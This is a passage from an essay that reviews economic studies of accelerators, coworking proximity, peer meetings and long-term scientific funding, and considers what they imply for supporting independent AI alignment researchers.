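Near this second line, the school raised the chance of later funding by an estimated 21 percentage points. Everyone who pitched already had the money and the desk, so this is the effect of adding the school to both. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from a loss of two points to a gain of 44, and it weakened further when the economists left out one influential company. A survey of participants gave a larger but even less precise estimate of 46 points. The school had no detectable effect on whether companies survived.

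The paper also reports that the school tripled the money raised, but this figure is hard to trust. It comes from an estimated increase of about 3 in a natural logarithm, which is not a tripling, and nearly all the applicants had raised nothing.

Founders kept full control of their companies and were judged at monthly meetings against goals they had set themselves. If the meetings caused the improvement, this is some of the best evidence that accountability can work without control over direction. But publicity could also have caused it, since an investor might have noticed a company on the website and never asked about its goals. In an earlier draft, *Business Accelerators and New-Venture Performance* (2015), Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee speculated that the benefit came from mentors' contacts and board-like oversight, but they could not separate the two.

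### What neighbours pick up from one another

Roche, Oettl and Catalini (2023), in *Proximate (Co-)Working*, studied what companies pass on to others that happen to sit near them, rather than whether a desk is worth having. Their data came from one of the largest technology coworking hubs in the United States, where 251 start-ups rented offices between August 2014 and January 2017. The managers filled empty rooms from a waiting list, so companies had little say in who their neighbours were. Neighbours were also no more alike than companies at opposite ends of a floor.

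The economists tracked the tools that companies used on their websites, such as software that records errors or analyses visitors' behaviour. In 53% of the 10,840 pairs of companies on the same floor, one company took up at least one tool that the other already used. The chance was about 2.5 percentage points higher if the two offices were within 20 metres' walk of each other. Beyond 20 metres, companies on the same floor generally influenced each other no more than companies on different floors did.

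Kitchens and other common areas extended this range. According to NBER's *Startup Chemistry and the Coworking Environment*, a summary of an earlier version of the paper, companies 21 to 30 metres apart became over four percentage points more likely to adopt each other's tools if they had access to a common area. Other pairs at that distance showed no increase.

An effect of 2.5 points is small, but the average company had 11 others within 20 metres, so it would adopt tools from about 0.3 more of those companies than if they had all been further away. Distance made no difference when there were few tools to choose from, and mattered more when there were many or when a company had never used that kind of tool before.

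A researcher choosing between a dozen software libraries for an experiment is in a similar position. But a tip from someone in the next room probably won't be enough for a researcher whose proof keeps failing, because she needs someone to follow a long argument.

Companies learned more from neighbours with whom they had less in common. Roche and colleagues compared companies by their markets, the tools they already used and the gender balance of their teams. Sitting close together raised the chance of adoption by about four percentage points for pairs that differed in all three ways, and by 1.4 points for other pairs.

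Yet people tended to spend time with others like themselves. The hub held a weekly lunch for about 250 people, and dissimilar companies were less likely to attend the same lunches, according to attendance records. Those that did were more likely to adopt each other's tools. Companies that went to the lunches and had a moderately varied set of neighbours were also the most likely to raise money. But people chose whether to go, so the last two results could reflect differences between those who went and those who didn't.

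The findings about distance are useful to anyone planning an office, although the hub was a single building full of digital companies and taking up a neighbour's software isn't always an improvement. The hub had 100,000 square feet on five floors, not much more than LISA's planned new office in London. In a building of that size, most members will sit too far apart to influence each other in this way. LISA could seat people with different specialisms near one another and put kitchens between groups that would otherwise never meet.

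Evidence from science is less encouraging. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2012) compared German university departments after the Nazi government began dismissing scientists in 1933. Some departments lost outstanding scientists and others lost nobody. If good colleagues nearby make scientists more productive, those who stayed in the departments with losses should have produced less than their counterparts elsewhere. Waldinger found no evidence of this in physics, chemistry or mathematics.

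Waldinger studied university scientists who already had posts and could write to specialists in other cities. A newcomer to alignment without such contacts might gain more from a shared office. An experienced theorist is more like those scientists, and may gain little from sharing one with good colleagues unless some of them work on the same problem.

### Regular meetings among peers

*Interfirm Relationships and Business Performance* (Cai and Szeidl, 2018) is the only one of these studies that used random assignment. In 2013, Cai and Szeidl worked with a government agency in Nanchang, China, to invite managers of young firms to join business associations. They selected 2,820 of the firms that expressed interest. They then randomly assigned 1,500 managers to groups of about ten and told the other 1,320 that there was no room.

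The groups met every month for a year, usually for about half a day. Members typically toured the host's firm and then talked for hours about borrowing, hiring, suppliers or management. Firms in the groups increased their sales by 8.1% relative to the others in the first year, with a margin of error from about 1% to 16%. A year after the programme ended, the difference was 10.3%. Their management practices also improved, according to both the managers and a separate survey of their workers.

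The benefit depended on who was in the group. Managers whose groupmates ran firms 10% larger saw their own sales rise by about 1% more. Larger firms also gained more from the meetings. Of the four types of group, only those made up of small firms in the same sector showed no general benefit. A group of junior researchers in one branch of alignment might have the same problem, since its members would tend to know the same things. Aether's members had this problem when they tried to advise one another.

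The economists also tested whether managers passed on useful information, by telling randomly chosen managers about a government grant for firms and a savings product for the managers' own money. Managers who hadn't been told were much more likely to apply if somebody in their group had. For the grant, the increase was 41 points in groups with little competition between members, but only about 20 points in groups with more. Competition made no difference to how news of the savings product spread.

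Alignment researchers often apply to the same few funders, so they may also be slow to tell each other about new grant rounds. They have less reason to keep quiet about a coding trick or a flaw in a friend's experiment. A group that wants frank discussion of funding could include people at different career stages or in different specialties, who are less likely to compete for the same money.

Some managers met regularly with one group and only once with another. In the first year, they did business with an average of 1.2 more people from their regular group, and they said they would trust its members with more money. This suggests that a series of ordinary meetings may build more working relationships than a single retreat.

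Members ran the discussions themselves, but the programme gave the groups a good deal of structure. The agency appointed a leader for each group to schedule the meetings, and a surveyor, usually a student, took notes. Managers had to attend at least 10 of the 12 meetings to receive an official certificate that improved their access to some government services. Average attendance was 87%. Aether's founders had no such outside structure and dropped some of their routines within three months.

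Cai and Szeidl estimated the total cost at about 117,000 yuan per manager, most of it the value of the manager's time, and the average gain in annual profit at about 250,000 yuan. They asked why managers hadn't organized such profitable meetings themselves. Finding and trusting strangers is hard, one person would have to do the organizing for everyone's benefit, and managers may not have expected to gain much. All three reasons could apply to independent researchers. A funder could deal with the organizing problem by paying someone for a few hours a month to convene a group.

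The managers had all volunteered, and their firms were on average twice as large as those that ignored the invitation. The results may not apply to people who have to be pushed into a group. Some of the gains came from finding customers and suppliers, which researchers don't need, although they do need collaborators.

Other business programmes have had mixed results. Cai and Szeidl note that most earlier studies of business training found no significant effect on sales or profits. A month of mentoring for very small businesses in Kenya raised profits by 20%, but the gain faded within a year. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Networking to Improve Business Performance in China*, the provincial authorities later extended the Nanchang programme to another 5,000 firms. Officials evidently found the results convincing, but the expansion didn't test them again.

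### Long terms and tolerance of failure

Research usually takes longer than business to produce results, and Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, studied a way of funding scientists that allows for this. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) pays biomedical researchers who continue to work at their own universities. This resembles an affiliation in which the outside body supplies the money and the host supplies the laboratory and colleagues.

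At the time of the study, HHMI appointed people for five years and let them change direction freely. Leading scientists reviewed their work and gave detailed criticism. The first review was lenient, and anyone who wasn't renewed got about two years of reduced funding to adjust. The usual alternative, a grant from the US National Institutes of Health, paid for a specific project over a shorter period and stopped abruptly if it wasn't renewed.

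The economists compared HHMI investigators with scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied on ordinary grants. They gave more weight to the prizewinners whose records most resembled the investigators', and looked at how each group's output changed over time. The HHMI investigators produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate. They also moved into new topics more often and produced more papers that did badly by the investigators' own earlier standards, as one would expect of people taking more risks.

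The features of HHMI's funding depend on one another. A long term gives a scientist time to try something that may not work, but only if one early failure won't end the appointment. Tolerating failure could also let someone spend five years on a hopeless idea, which detailed criticism makes less likely. A funder that copied only the long term would lose this protection, and one that added frequent, strict reviews to short grants would discourage the risky work it hoped to support.

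The study provides weaker evidence than a randomized experiment would, because HHMI chose its investigators carefully and its committees may have seen promise that doesn't show up in a publication record. The appointment also brought generous funding and prestige, which could account for some of the highly cited papers. These scientists had already proved themselves, so their success doesn't reliably predict how a recent graduate would use five years of freedom.

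### What carries over to alignment research

The business studies had outcomes that were easy to count, such as sales, which are a reasonable measure of how a firm is doing. Alignment research has no comparable measure. Papers, citations and grants are easy to count, but an arrangement could increase all three by steering people towards fashionable topics. The Chilean result has a similar problem, since a company can raise more money from investors without becoming a better company. A study of alignment researchers would probably need experienced judges with different views of the field to assess the work without knowing who had received support.

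When progress is slow, it matters when a study measures results. The meetings in Nanchang affected sales within a year, while a theory of how goals form in a neural network might look like a failure for three years and then turn out to be right. A study that stopped after one year would favour arrangements that push people towards quick experiments. Judging by HHMI's record, this could be a serious mistake, at least with experienced scientists.

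The findings on regular meetings are the most likely to carry over, because they depend least on the field of research. People in most kinds of work put off difficult decisions and fail to notice when a plan has stopped making sense. A monthly meeting sets a date when they must explain themselves. Fellows on the 2024 MATS extension, who directed most of their own research, said they valued their research managers partly for this reason. The Chilean and Chinese studies make it more plausible that such meetings change results as well as how people feel about them.

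The case for a desk alone is weaker. The Chilean study couldn't show that money and office space helped, and the coworking study found a small effect on a simple kind of decision. Waldinger found no benefit from good colleagues nearby. These results don't rule out a large gain for some people, but a funder shouldn't assume that a typical researcher will gain the roughly 14% needed to justify a desk at Lightcone's costs.

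The biggest obstacle to testing these arrangements directly is the small number of researchers. If half of unsupported researchers produce something that judges consider valuable, and a new arrangement raises that share to 60%, a study would need about 400 people in each group, or 800 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. MATS had only 631 alumni in August 2026. A comparison of the 63 people on its summer waiting list with 63 fellows who narrowly got in would reliably detect only a difference of at least about 25 percentage points.

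Funders could learn more from small numbers of grantees by testing one part of an arrangement at a time. For example, a funder with 80 grantees could offer all of them a research manager but randomly choose half to start six months earlier. The other half would wait only six months, and the funder could compare the two groups before the second one started. With 40 people in each group, the test would be too small to detect modest effects on research quality. But the funder could measure things that change sooner and vary less by chance, such as how many weeks people spend on an approach before they show it to a critic.
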